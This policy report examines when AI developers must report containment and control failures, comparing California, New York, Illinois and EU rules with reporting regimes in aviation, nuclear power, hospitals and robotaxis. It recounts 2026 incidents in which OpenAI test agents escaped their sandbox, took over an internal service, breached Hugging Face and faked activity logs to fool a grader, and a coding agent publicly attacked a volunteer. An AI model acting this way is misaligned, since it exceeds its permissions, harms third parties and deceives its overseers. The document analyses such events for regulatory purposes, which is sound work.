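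In July 2025, the bill would have required developers to disclose any theft of or tampering with model weights that could lead to safety risks, but an amendment on 5 September limited this to cases of injury or death, the San Francisco Public Press reports. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the Public Press that theft matters even before anyone is hurt because whoever fully controls a stolen model can train its safeguards away. Weight theft is a precursor as this report uses the term, so California's legislators considered precursor-based reporting for it and then dropped the idea. The same amendment lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50, and a spokesman for the bill's author recalled that they "had to pick a number."

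### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act changed more. Its earlier version defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage, but it required developers to report some events before such harm occurred. According to the San Francisco Public Press, developers had to report events including a model acting without a user's request, the theft or escape of a model, and the loss of human control, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

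Sidhu and colleagues note that the final version instead adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 uses essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta (2026) add in *AI Goes Off Script* that both laws take effect at the start of 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California. A decision California's legislators made late in one session will therefore determine what developers must report in three states.

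### The EU's serious incidents

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to somebody's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

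Unlike the other categories, the category for fundamental rights includes breaches that are not serious. If an escaped agent reads one customer's private file on a company's server, the developer may have to report an infringement of data-protection law. Yet the developer may not have to report anything if the agent takes over the whole server while no personal data is stored there.

Two duties use this definition. One, in Article 73, applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring. They have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. Under draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), an incident counts as the cause of a harm if the harm would probably not have occurred without the incident, and indirect effects are included.

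Article 55 applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Act's definition has no category for cybersecurity breaches. Fischer and Presta report that the Commission's guidance counts them as serious incidents, but the guidance is not binding. A company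 that has signed the Code, as OpenAI has, therefore seems to have committed to reporting more than the Act clearly requires.

### Three events under each rule

The table below applies these laws to OpenAI's incidents from May to July 2026. Its agents reached the internet without permission in May, took over the internal package service in June and broke into Hugging Face in July. No court has ruled on any of these events, so the entries are judgements about how the laws' wording applies. The EU rows do not address whether the Act covers models that are still being tested.

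| Rule | Internet access (26 May) | Takeover of the package service (from 26 June) | Hugging Face breach (11–13 July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: weight theft, catastrophe, loss of control | No | No | No |
| California: deception | Probably not | Doubtful | Arguable |
| New York (final version) and Illinois, from 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| New York (earlier version) | Arguable | Probably | Probably |
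| EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | No | No | Doubtful |
| EU Code of Practice: cybersecurity breach | Doubtful | Arguable | Probably |

None of the three incidents is known to have caused injury or major damage, so none meets the threshold in the first row. The breach may have harmed Hugging Face somewhat, since agents ran commands on its servers and copied private code, but this probably was not "serious harm to property".

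New York's earlier version gives a different result because it did not require harm or deception. In all three events, agents did things nobody had asked for. In May, it would have been hard to decide whether a few agents' use of the internet was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of mass casualties. The evidence was much stronger by late June, when the agents had administrator rights over a shared service during a test of hacking ability.

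The deadlines matter too. Suppose all three events had been reportable, with the clock starting on the day OpenAI's staff knew of each one.

| Event, and when staff knew | 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | 5 days (EU Code) | 15 days (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access, about 26 May | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| Package service, 27 June | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| Hugging Face breach, 20 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

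Under California's deadline, a report of the June takeover could have arrived as late as 12 July, in the middle of the breach. Under a 72-hour rule, it would have arrived 11 days before the breach began. Whether the earlier report would have helped depends on what the recipient did with it. The nuclear regulator received the report on Davis-Besse in 1977 in good time, but the report changed nothing at Three Mile Island.

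### Whether the breach counted as deception

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told California legislators at a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office said in a statement to Mission Local, the San Francisco news site that reported his remark, that the law is not meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents.

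Snow was plainly right about three of the four categories. The fourth, deception, is harder to judge. Two lawyers, Arnold and Llerena (2026), had already examined it in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They concluded that the breach might satisfy any one part of the definition, but that it was far less clear that it satisfied all of them.

They were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because the public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. At the end of August, more than two weeks after Snow spoke, the outside investigators reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which answered much of that question. OpenAI says the attempts it saw failed, but the law covers a model that uses deceptive techniques "to subvert" controls or monitoring, which seems to describe the aim rather than the result.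 A lawyer for OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to fool a program that marks tests, which is neither a control nor a monitor.

California's AI law excludes an evaluation only if it was designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. OpenAI's evaluation, ExploitGym, was designed to elicit hacking, and Arnold and Llerena point out that, as far as anyone knows, its designers did not anticipate an attack on a real company. The exclusion therefore probably does not apply, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

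Arnold and Llerena consider the remaining requirement, that the deception demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. They argue that almost every improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible damage, and that a breach with little financial harm and no injuries is far from a billion-dollar disaster. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk lists autonomous cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could happen, and the agents did both. The argument for reporting looks stronger than Snow's remark suggested, at least since August, though a developer acting in good faith could still have decided not to report.

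The definition is hard to meet mainly because an event must satisfy every part of it. If a developer's lawyer thought each of four requirements was 70% likely to be met, and treated them as independent, the chance of meeting all four would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Arnold and Llerena's more basic objection is that finding out whether a model was deceptive, or whether an event reveals a greater risk, usually takes an investigation, and reports are meant to let the government start one. Under the current wording, the developer has to finish much of that investigation before it knows whether it must report.

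### What the European Commission has done

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. It is unclear whether it had to.

Part of the dispute is about the definition in Article 3(49). In the subtitle of *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) describe the breach as reportable under the Act. They warn that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite the same article but write that the definition arguably would not cover the attack, because it led to none of the listed harms. The definition's wording supports Fischer and Presta's reading, unless the Commission's non-binding guidance on cybersecurity breaches is right.

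The rest of the dispute is about models in testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules, since the main model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. Küsters calls the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release. MLex (2026) reports that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that nobody knows how it applies when a model escapes from a closed test into real systems. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover some models that companies never release.

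The exemption makes sense for experiments that stay in the laboratory. It is hard to see why it should still apply once the model being tested has broken into someone else's servers, but this is a stronger argument for changing the law than for claiming that it already covers such tests.

OpenAI also filed a report about the German wiki that its agents had used as a message board. The Commission confirmed this but would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met the Act's standard of "without undue delay". These two filings count somewhat in favour of the EU's approach, because a company facing a vague duty and possible fines reported events that may not have met the definition. But a company that reports without being sure it has to also has considerable freedom over timing and detail. In June, an OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal.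 Australia learned of the intrusion a month after OpenAI discovered it, and Fischer and Presta report that the news came in an email to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised.

The AI Office found the documents on the summer's incidents inadequate. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report of 14 October, the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information on security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, almost three weeks after the breach ended.

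In early December a Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies, although some accounts describe these requests as an investigation. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A case on those grounds could end in a fine without settling whether either company was required to report anything.

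California's Attorney General has also announced an investigation of the breach. In both places, the authorities learned of the event because companies chose to disclose it, and they are using other powers to ask for information about it.

### A stress test of reporting criteria

One breach might be an unlucky exception. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, looked for weaknesses across a wider range of cases. They wrote a set of eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. The criteria concern:

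1. whether AI was a cause
2. whether the event falls in an excluded field, such as the military
3. whether it belongs to a short list of dangers that always need a response
4. whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents
5. the type and severity of the harm
6. whether the harm can spread across borders
7. whether it is irreversible
8. whether it was a near miss that reveals a wider weakness

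They then applied the criteria to ten incidents, most of them documented cases, and classed five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as a state-backed spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. They worked less well for harm that builds up. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of real people without their consent, but each image alone fell below the threshold. The researchers escalated the case only after grouping the images.

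Gomez and colleagues identify four features of existing rules that lead regulators to miss incidents:

- The rules require confirmed harm even for dangers that somebody has to stop beforehand.
- They assess each incident separately, so small ones never add up.
- They use legal tests that developers cannot apply to their own data. To use the EU's category for fundamental rights, a developer would first have to list every relevant obligation and decide what a breach of each one looks like in a log.
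- They expect separate events with a beginning and an end, whereas some harms are continuous. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking.

The requirement that harm be confirmed is the most important of these for containment failures. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer may see a model help somebody with a biological weapon, or find that the model's weights have been copied outside the company, and never learn what happened next. People who could see the harm may not know that AI was involved. Assessing incidents separately is also a problem, because a note asking for a missing file, a few agents on the internet and a hijacked package service each look minor on their own.

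The study is weaker evidence than its title suggests. It tested the researchers' own criteria, not the laws, so it doesn't show how many of the ten incidents California or the EU would have missed. The four features come mostly from reading the legal texts. The researchers chose the ten incidents to cover different kinds of risk, and acknowledge that other assessors might have classified some of them differently. Their severity scale also includes a step that requires judgement, which they used to escalate the Grok images and the psychological harm, although neither had reached the "severe" level in any single category.

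Gomez and colleagues also cite the wrong definition from SB 53, which has two. They say weight theft becomes reportable when it results in death, injury or property damage. That wording comes from the section on whistleblowers, where it helps determine which employees the law protects. The reporting rule leaves out property damage, so it is narrower than they thought, which strengthens their criticism.

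Removing the harm requirement doesn't solve everything either. Their list of dangers that always need a response includes loss of developer control. In one case they class as loss of control, an AI coding agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project, but the result was only an "alert". Nobody had identified the operator or the model, and any rule about control requires somebody to know who was supposed to have it.

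### The case for severity thresholds

One advantage of severity thresholds is certainty. A company can usually tell whether somebody has died, and a law with penalties of up to $1 million per violation should let companies know in advance what it covers. Gomez and colleagues dislike California's figures but accept that they provide clear trigger points. Disagreement among lawyers about SB 53 offers some further support, because it is mostly about deception, the one category that does not depend on harm.

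The trouble with that category, though, is vague wording such as "deceptive" and "materially increased". Whether an agent reached the internet from a machine that its operator had cut off is a question of fact, often easier to settle than whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide. Severity rules also use vague terms, such as "serious harm" and "loss of control". The argument from certainty is a good reason to write definitions that an engineer can apply, but it does not show that only harm can be defined clearly.

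Severity thresholds also produce few reports, which matters to a state emergency office that has to handle wildfires and earthquakes. A loose rule could send it more reports than it can review. Anthropic's search of its own transcripts, for example, produced 9.2 million flags and only four serious incidents. Evidence from industry also suggests that regulators should be selective, because the total number of minor events is a poor guide to the risk of disaster.

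So far, however, the American definition may have produced no mandatory reports of escapes. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout has clearly met it, in a year when models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all broke into other organisations' systems. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and it may have very little to summarise. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If qualifying events almost never happen, an office that receives no reports cannot tell whether companies are being careful or ignoring the law. The American nuclear regulator received 165 event reports in 2024 and quickly dismissed most of them, so a reporting rule can produce a steady supply of reports without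 producing millions.

Developers also have reason to worry about confidentiality, because a report on an internal test may reveal an unreleased model's abilities or an unfixed software flaw. California's legislators found that disclosing such reports could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident, so they exempted the reports from the state's public records law and told officials to weigh trade secrets and security before passing them on. Confidentiality protects a company's secrets whether or not anybody was hurt, so this concern supports careful handling more than a high reporting threshold. It still has some force because the office may send reports to the legislature and the federal government, and each new reader makes a leak more likely.

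Companies may also test less if tests create legal duties. Arnold and Llerena, who want broader reporting, acknowledge that if a duty arises only when a company assesses its risks, the company has a reason to assess them badly or not at all. This is a strong argument for excluding deception that researchers deliberately provoke, but a much weaker one for excluding a test that escapes its controlled setting, because the people affected never agreed to take part.

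The Office of Emergency Services is also right that the law should not cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. If a criminal tricks an employee into giving away a password, that is an ordinary security problem, and telling an AI safety regulator about it would achieve little. But the office's statement does not explain why the law should also exclude the Hugging Face breach, in which the company's own models carried out the attack.

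The office's position is easier to defend as a reading of what the legislators intended, because they narrowed a draft that had covered weight theft without injury. Governor Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law does require the state's Department of Technology to review some of its definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The review covers "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who must report, but not "critical safety incident", which determines what they must report.

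## How aviation, nuclear power and other industries decide which near misses must be reported

Other industries have had decades to work out what a company must report when nobody has been hurt. Each of their rules is based on something a pilot, plant operator or bank can observe soon after the event, such as a failed barrier or the amount of gas that escaped.

### Ways of drawing the line below harm

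Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, covers "serious incidents" as well as accidents. In *Identification of serious incidents*, ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, defines a serious incident as one whose circumstances show "a high probability of an accident". A note to the definition says that an accident and a serious incident differ "only in the result" (quoted in Godley, 2020).

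Hong Kong's air accident investigators, the AAIA, classify an incident by asking whether it could credibly have become an accident and, if so, how many defences were left and how robust they were. They count only the defences that worked and any still in place behind them. The event is an ordinary incident if several of these would have had to fail together to cause an accident, and a serious one if few or none remained or if only luck prevented the accident. This method is a rough version of the nuclear analysts' precursor score, with two grades instead of a probability.

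Annex 13 also lists examples, including take-offs from a taxiway, near collisions that force a crew to swerve, and cabin fires, even if the crew puts them out. The list is only a guide, and the AAIA may still class a listed event as ordinary if effective defences remained. A working paper for ICAO warns that states may leave serious incidents uninvestigated because each state decides what qualifies, and Godley reports that ICAO had noticed fewer investigations than it expected.

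The World Health Organization (WHO) leaves less room for judgement. Under its International Health Regulations (2005), governments must report a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild-type polio or a new subtype of human influenza within 24 hours of assessing it, even if the patient recovers. For other events, they ask whether the health impact is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread across borders and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. They must report the event if the answer to at least two of these questions is yes. These questions can catch dangers that are too new to be on a list, such as the virus that caused the pneumonia cases in Wuhan in December 2019.

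American nuclear rules require operators to report damage to safety barriers. Under 10 CFR 50.72, an operator must tell the NRC within eight hours if the condition of a plant, "including its principal safety barriers", is "seriously degraded". Under 10 CFR 50.73, a written report must follow within 60 days. The corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse in 2002 clearly fits this description, although it had hurt nobody. Section 50.73 also covers cases in which "a single cause or condition" disables safety equipment that should fail independently, whether or not the plant needed the equipment at the time. These common-cause failures make a precursor much more dangerous than a simple count of barriers suggests. "Seriously degraded" is no more precise than some of the wording in California's SB 53, but the NRC publishes a long guide, NUREG-1022, with worked examples to help operators interpret it.

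After the Texas City explosion, the American Petroleum Institute introduced Recommended Practice 754, a voluntary standard for refineries and chemical plants that grades events in four tiers. Tier 1 covers releases of material that cause serious harm, as well as releases that exceed a set quantity within an hour, even if they hurt nobody. Tier 2 covers smaller releases. Tier 3 covers "challenges to safety systems", such as pressure that rises past a safe limit and opens a relief valve. Tier 4 covers lapses in routine, such as overdue inspections. At the fuel depot, Tuesday's stuck gauge would be in Tier 3, because the switch had to stop the pump. Wednesday's spill would be in Tier 1 or 2, depending on how much petrol escaped.

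Companies publish their figures for the top two tiers and use the others inside the plant. This keeps the public count small and fairly comparable between firms, but outsiders rarely see the Tier 3 events, which are the best precursors.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It sets numerical reporting thresholds for computer failures and adds small failures together. An incident is generally "major" if it affects a critical service and passes at least two thresholds, such as more than 100,000 affected clients or more than two hours of downtime. A malicious intrusion into systems behind a critical service can qualify without passing two thresholds if it might lead to a loss of data.

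Smaller incidents count as one major incident if they happen at least twice in six months, have "the same apparent root cause" and together meet the test. Suppose a faulty update takes a bank's payments offline three times in a month, for 50 minutes each time, and each outage affects a different 40,000 customers. No single outage passes either threshold, but together they last 150 minutes and affect 120,000 customers, so the bank has to report them. This rule addresses a weakness Gomez and colleagues found in AI rules, which assess each incident separately. It works only if the firm investigates small failures well enough to recognise a shared cause.

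### Confidential reporting and immunity

Mandatory rules work best for events that leave a trace. A pilot who misreads an instruction and corrects the mistake may be the only person who knows about it.

In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots, but no national scheme existed to warn other airlines. About six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

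The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no such power, took over collecting reports in 1976 and still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its staff remove names before they share a report. The FAA waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who reports within ten days, though it can still record the violation. To qualify, the breach must have been inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and been the pilot's first proven violation in five years.

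| Scheme | Who reports | Who receives the reports | Protection for the reporter | Reports a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC event reports | Plant operators, by law | The regulator | No general immunity | 165 (2024) |
| US automated-vehicle order | Named companies, by law | The regulator, which publishes most of the data | No general immunity | About 9,600 expected, including updates |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, by choice | NASA | Confidentiality and a conditional waiver of penalties | About 100,000 |
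| England's national patient safety system | Mostly hospital staff, through their employers | The health service | Mostly anonymous, no legal immunity | Over 2 million |

Aviation's voluntary scheme receives about 600 times as many reports as the nuclear regulator, but comparing the two figures doesn't show which industry is more dangerous. Nuclear plants must report events according to how far safety had degraded. Pilots choose what to report to NASA, partly to protect their licences, so nobody can calculate from pilots' reports how often a particular mistake happens.

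In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed reporting in nine American industries and found that few schemes both produce safety lessons and hold companies accountable. The two aims call for opposite designs, because people admit less to a regulator that may fine them. To address this, the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers alongside its enforcement.

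From 2001, Danish law required air traffic controllers to report certain events. They could be punished for not reporting, but not for the mistake they reported, unless it involved gross negligence or an accident. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international group of aviation safety specialists, records that reports to the Danish air traffic service rose from 15 in the year before the change to 980 in the first year after it. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Nothing suggests that flying in Denmark became more dangerous that year, so the earlier figures had apparently missed most incidents.

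### Does reporting reduce accidents?

The evidence that good reporting schemes uncover hidden events is much stronger than the evidence that they prevent accidents. *The importance of near miss reporting to further improve safety performance* (Jones, Kirchsteiger and Bjerke, 1999) describes two parts of the Norwegian company Norsk Hydro, one offshore and one onshore. As near-miss reports rose from almost none to about one a year for every two workers, injuries that led to time off fell by about 75% offshore and 60% onshore. But the company was making other safety improvements over the same years, and the study had no comparison group. It also counted everyday injuries, which are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

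The risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the FAA. The agency credits a joint programme in which airlines, manufacturers and regulators studied safety data, along with new aircraft, new regulations and other work. No one has measured how much reporting contributed to the fall.

The same difficulty goes back to the start of the confidential scheme. After the crash near Dulles, the FAA also required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. This requirement and the reporting scheme began within months of each other, so we can't tell from a later fall in such crashes which one worked. The device is the more likely explanation for any fall in these crashes because it warns pilots at the moment of danger.

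Fatal accidents are so rare that even a clean experiment could easily miss a large benefit from reporting. Suppose a new reporting scheme cut the expected number of fatal accidents in a decade by a third, from 15 to 10. By chance alone, the difference between the two decades' counts would have a standard deviation of √(15 + 10) = 5, as large as the improvement. A test at the usual significance level would detect the improvement only about one time in six. The lack of proof that reporting prevents crashes is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't.

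Hospitals have enough deaths to allow a better test of whether reporting rates track safety. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell et al., 2015) compared English hospitals' reporting rates with their outcomes. Hospitals that reported more incidents did not have significantly higher or lower death rates, though they faced fewer legal claims. A high rate can mean that a hospital is dangerous or that its staff report incidents honestly, and the two effects may cancel out. But the result does not support the idea that more reporting by itself saves lives.

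### Hospitals: many reports, little learning

England's national system for reporting patient safety incidents has collected millions of reports since 2003, but it still misses most incidents. Sari and colleagues compared the case notes of 1,006 admissions to one large hospital with the hospital's incident reports (*Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS hospital*, 2007). The two sources together revealed 324 incidents, of which staff had reported 54 (17%). The reporting system had picked up six of the 110 admissions in which an incident harmed the patient. By contrast, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's schemes capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Bird strikes are easier to detect because they usually leave a mark that a mechanic will find, whereas the only trace of a wrong dose may be a line in the patient's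 notes.

Some hazards persisted even though they were widely known. Some patients receive food through a tube that runs from the nose to the stomach, and if the tube enters a lung instead, the feed can kill them. The English health service sent hospitals alerts about this in 2005, 2011 and 2013. Another alert, in 2016, reported 95 cases from September 2011 to March 2016. The patient died in 32 of them.

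Hospitals used more than three million such tubes in that period, so the error was rare, and the alerts may have made it rarer. But the reports had already identified the danger and the checks that prevent it. Further reports could add little until hospitals made sure that staff on every ward carried out those checks.

Carl Macrae, a safety researcher, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that health care had copied aviation's collection of reports without its capacity to investigate them. Airlines use reports to decide what to investigate, whereas hospitals often just count them. This seems right, though the warnings before Three Mile Island showed that investigation alone is not enough.

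### Moving a threshold: automated vehicles

In June 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) raised the threshold for reporting crashes of automated vehicles. Its order, first issued in 2021, covers two kinds of system. An *automated driving system*, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving in at least some conditions. A *Level 2* system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human driver stays alert. A company must report a crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

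NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out the new rules, and NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* compare them with the old ones.

| Event | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital treatment | Within one day | Within five days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Within one day if involved | Within five days if struck |
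| Level 2 crash whose only trigger is a tow truck | Within five days | No report |
| Minor damage, automated driving system | Monthly, any amount | Monthly, if damage exceeds $1,000, or if the vehicle hit something or crashed alone |
| One crash, several companies | Each reports | Usually one reports |

For automated driving systems, the order still covers events that fall well short of serious harm. Companies must report a robotaxi scraping a post even if the repair costs $50. They no longer have to report some minor crashes, mainly those in which another vehicle bumped into the robotaxi and did little damage. In effect, NHTSA kept the minor events that were more likely to reflect how the system drives.

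NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that, after reading thousands of reports, its staff considered "fender bender" cases less likely to lead to useful action. The agency dropped the one-day deadline partly because staff often did not follow up for several days. It also declined to require reports of near misses, saying they would add to companies' work. By its figures, a report takes two hours and costs about $253, so 10,000 near-miss reports a year would cost the industry roughly $2.5 million. The harder problems are defining a near miss for a car that brakes thousands of times a day and finding staff to read the reports.

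The total number of reports rose despite the new order. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 incidents with automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, when the higher threshold applied for about half the year. Waymo accounts for roughly two thirds of the reports, and its own figures imply that its cars drove about three times as many driverless miles in 2025 as in 2024.

A rate per mile is more informative. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, identifies 455 driverless Waymo crashes from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million driverless miles by January 2025, which gives about 8.0 reported crashes per million miles. For June 2025 to April 2026, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 Waymo crashes in four cities over an estimated 116 million miles, or 5.6 per million. Reports per mile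 fell by about 30%. The true fall may be larger, because Jang removed doubtful cases that the later count seems to include. But Waymo's cars may also have become safer, so these figures don't show how much of the fall came from the new rule.

Reports on Level 2 systems seem to have increased even though the reporting rule for them became narrower. According to an Associated Press story in Carrier Management (2025), there were 1,040 crashes involving these systems in the 12 months before the change, more than 800 of them in Teslas. NHTSA now expects about 3,700 initial reports a year and says this is consistent with what it has received. The comparison is inexact because it sets crashes against reports, but the spread of the technology probably explains much of the rise.

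The agency wanted the remaining reports to be more useful. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that 78% of 736 crashes reported under the old rule were too minor for a reasonable person to tell the police about. If the new threshold had filtered out many of these, the share of reported crashes that were serious should have risen. Jang's totals allow a rough check, since subtracting the 2021 to 2024 crashes from the full set leaves those from January 2025 to August 2026.

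| Share of reported crashes that meet each test | 2021–2024 (828 crashes) | January 2025–August 2026 (1,622 crashes) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible injury or worse, or an airbag opened | 12% | 13% |
| The same, or any vehicle towed | 29% | 50% |
| Description suggests police might have been told | 36% | 20% |

The answer depends on the test. The share of crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment hardly changed. When towing is also counted, the share rose sharply, but Jang warns that robotaxi companies tow cars that cannot restart themselves, whatever the damage. The last row suggests the opposite. It is based on a language model's classification of the companies' descriptions, which often leave out facts given elsewhere in the same report. In 46% of the crashes where a company had named a police agency in a separate field, the model classified the crash as too minor to report because the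 description never mentioned the police.

The later period also includes more than five months under the old rule, and the mix of vehicles and cities changed. Still, there is no clear sign that the crashes reported to NHTSA were more serious under the higher threshold. It did reduce paperwork. The agency estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year on reports, down from 31,319, though part of the reduction comes from dropping duplicate reports and empty monthly ones.

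The change also led Waymo to stop comparing its rate of all crashes, however minor, with that of human drivers (Waymo, 2025). The new rule covers some kinds of minor crash more fully than others, and no figures for human drivers have the same gaps. Waymo accepts that the rule may suit a search for defects. It still compares rates of crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, because the rule still covers all of them. A regulator that changes a threshold should therefore expect a break in some of its trend data.

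According to Scientific American's *Self-Driving Cars Have New Rules in the U.S. Here’s Why That Matters*, sceptics fear that the loss of routine crash data will weaken an early warning system. They have a point about defects that first show up in minor crashes. If a software update made robotaxis brake for no reason, the first sign might be a series of minor rear-end collisions, which companies no longer have to report. NHTSA acknowledges that a stationary automated vehicle can contribute to a crash, but relies on complaints, news stories and more severe crashes to reveal the pattern.

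Mandatory reports can show things that news stories miss. When Cruise, a robotaxi company, had to suspend its service in October 2023, its collision reports to California fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Abraham and colleagues found no such drop in the AI Incident Database, which relies on the media. But companies can leave things out of their own reports. NHTSA later found that Cruise had not fully reported the crash behind the suspension, in which its car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Penalties under the order can reach $27,874 a day for each violation, but they give companies a reason to be truthful only if somebody is likely to check.

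A company must also know about a crash before it can report it. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's Level 2 system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when federal investigators called after a month. Its cars sent back data for its development work, but Ford had not designed that data collection to detect crashes. Both crashes were far above any threshold NHTSA has used, so a lower threshold would not have brought either report sooner.

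## Where to set the reporting threshold for AI containment and control failures

Every incident report takes time to write and time to read, so somebody has to decide which events are worth the trouble. One way is to compare a report's expected benefit with its cost, and to require the report when

*p* × *L* × *r* > *c*

Here *p* is the conditional probability of catastrophe, *L* is the loss a catastrophe would cause, *r* is the share of the risk that a report would remove, and *c* is the cost of making and handling the report. The expected loss from another event of the same kind is *pL*, and a report would avert *rpL* of it.

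### What the rule implies

Suppose *L* is $1 billion, the amount of property damage in California's definition of catastrophic risk, and a report costs $50,000 and removes 1% of the risk. The report is then worth making if *p* is above 50,000 / (1,000,000,000 × 0.01), which is 0.5%, or one in 200. If *L* is $100 billion, about what nuclear researchers have assumed for a damaged reactor core, the threshold falls to 0.005%, or one in 20,000. These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured *r* for an AI reporting rule, and the true *L* could be far above either figure.

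The cost of reporting matters as much as the loss, and it varies enormously with the kind of report. A robotaxi crash report costs about $253, based on the US road safety agency's figures. The table uses a similar assumed cost for one log entry and a guess of $5 million for a full independent investigation.

| Kind of report | Assumed cost | Worth making if *p* exceeds (*L* = $1 billion) | Worth making if *p* exceeds (*L* = $100 billion) |
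|---|---|---|---|
| Line in a log | $250 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 4 million |
| Written report | $50,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Independent investigation | $5 million | 1 in 2 | 1 in 200 |

The table keeps *r* at 1% throughout, which understates how much risk an investigation can remove. If an investigation removed 10% of the risk, its thresholds would fall to 1 in 20 and 1 in 2,000. Either way, a single threshold for all reports makes little sense, because an event can be worth logging without being worth investigating.

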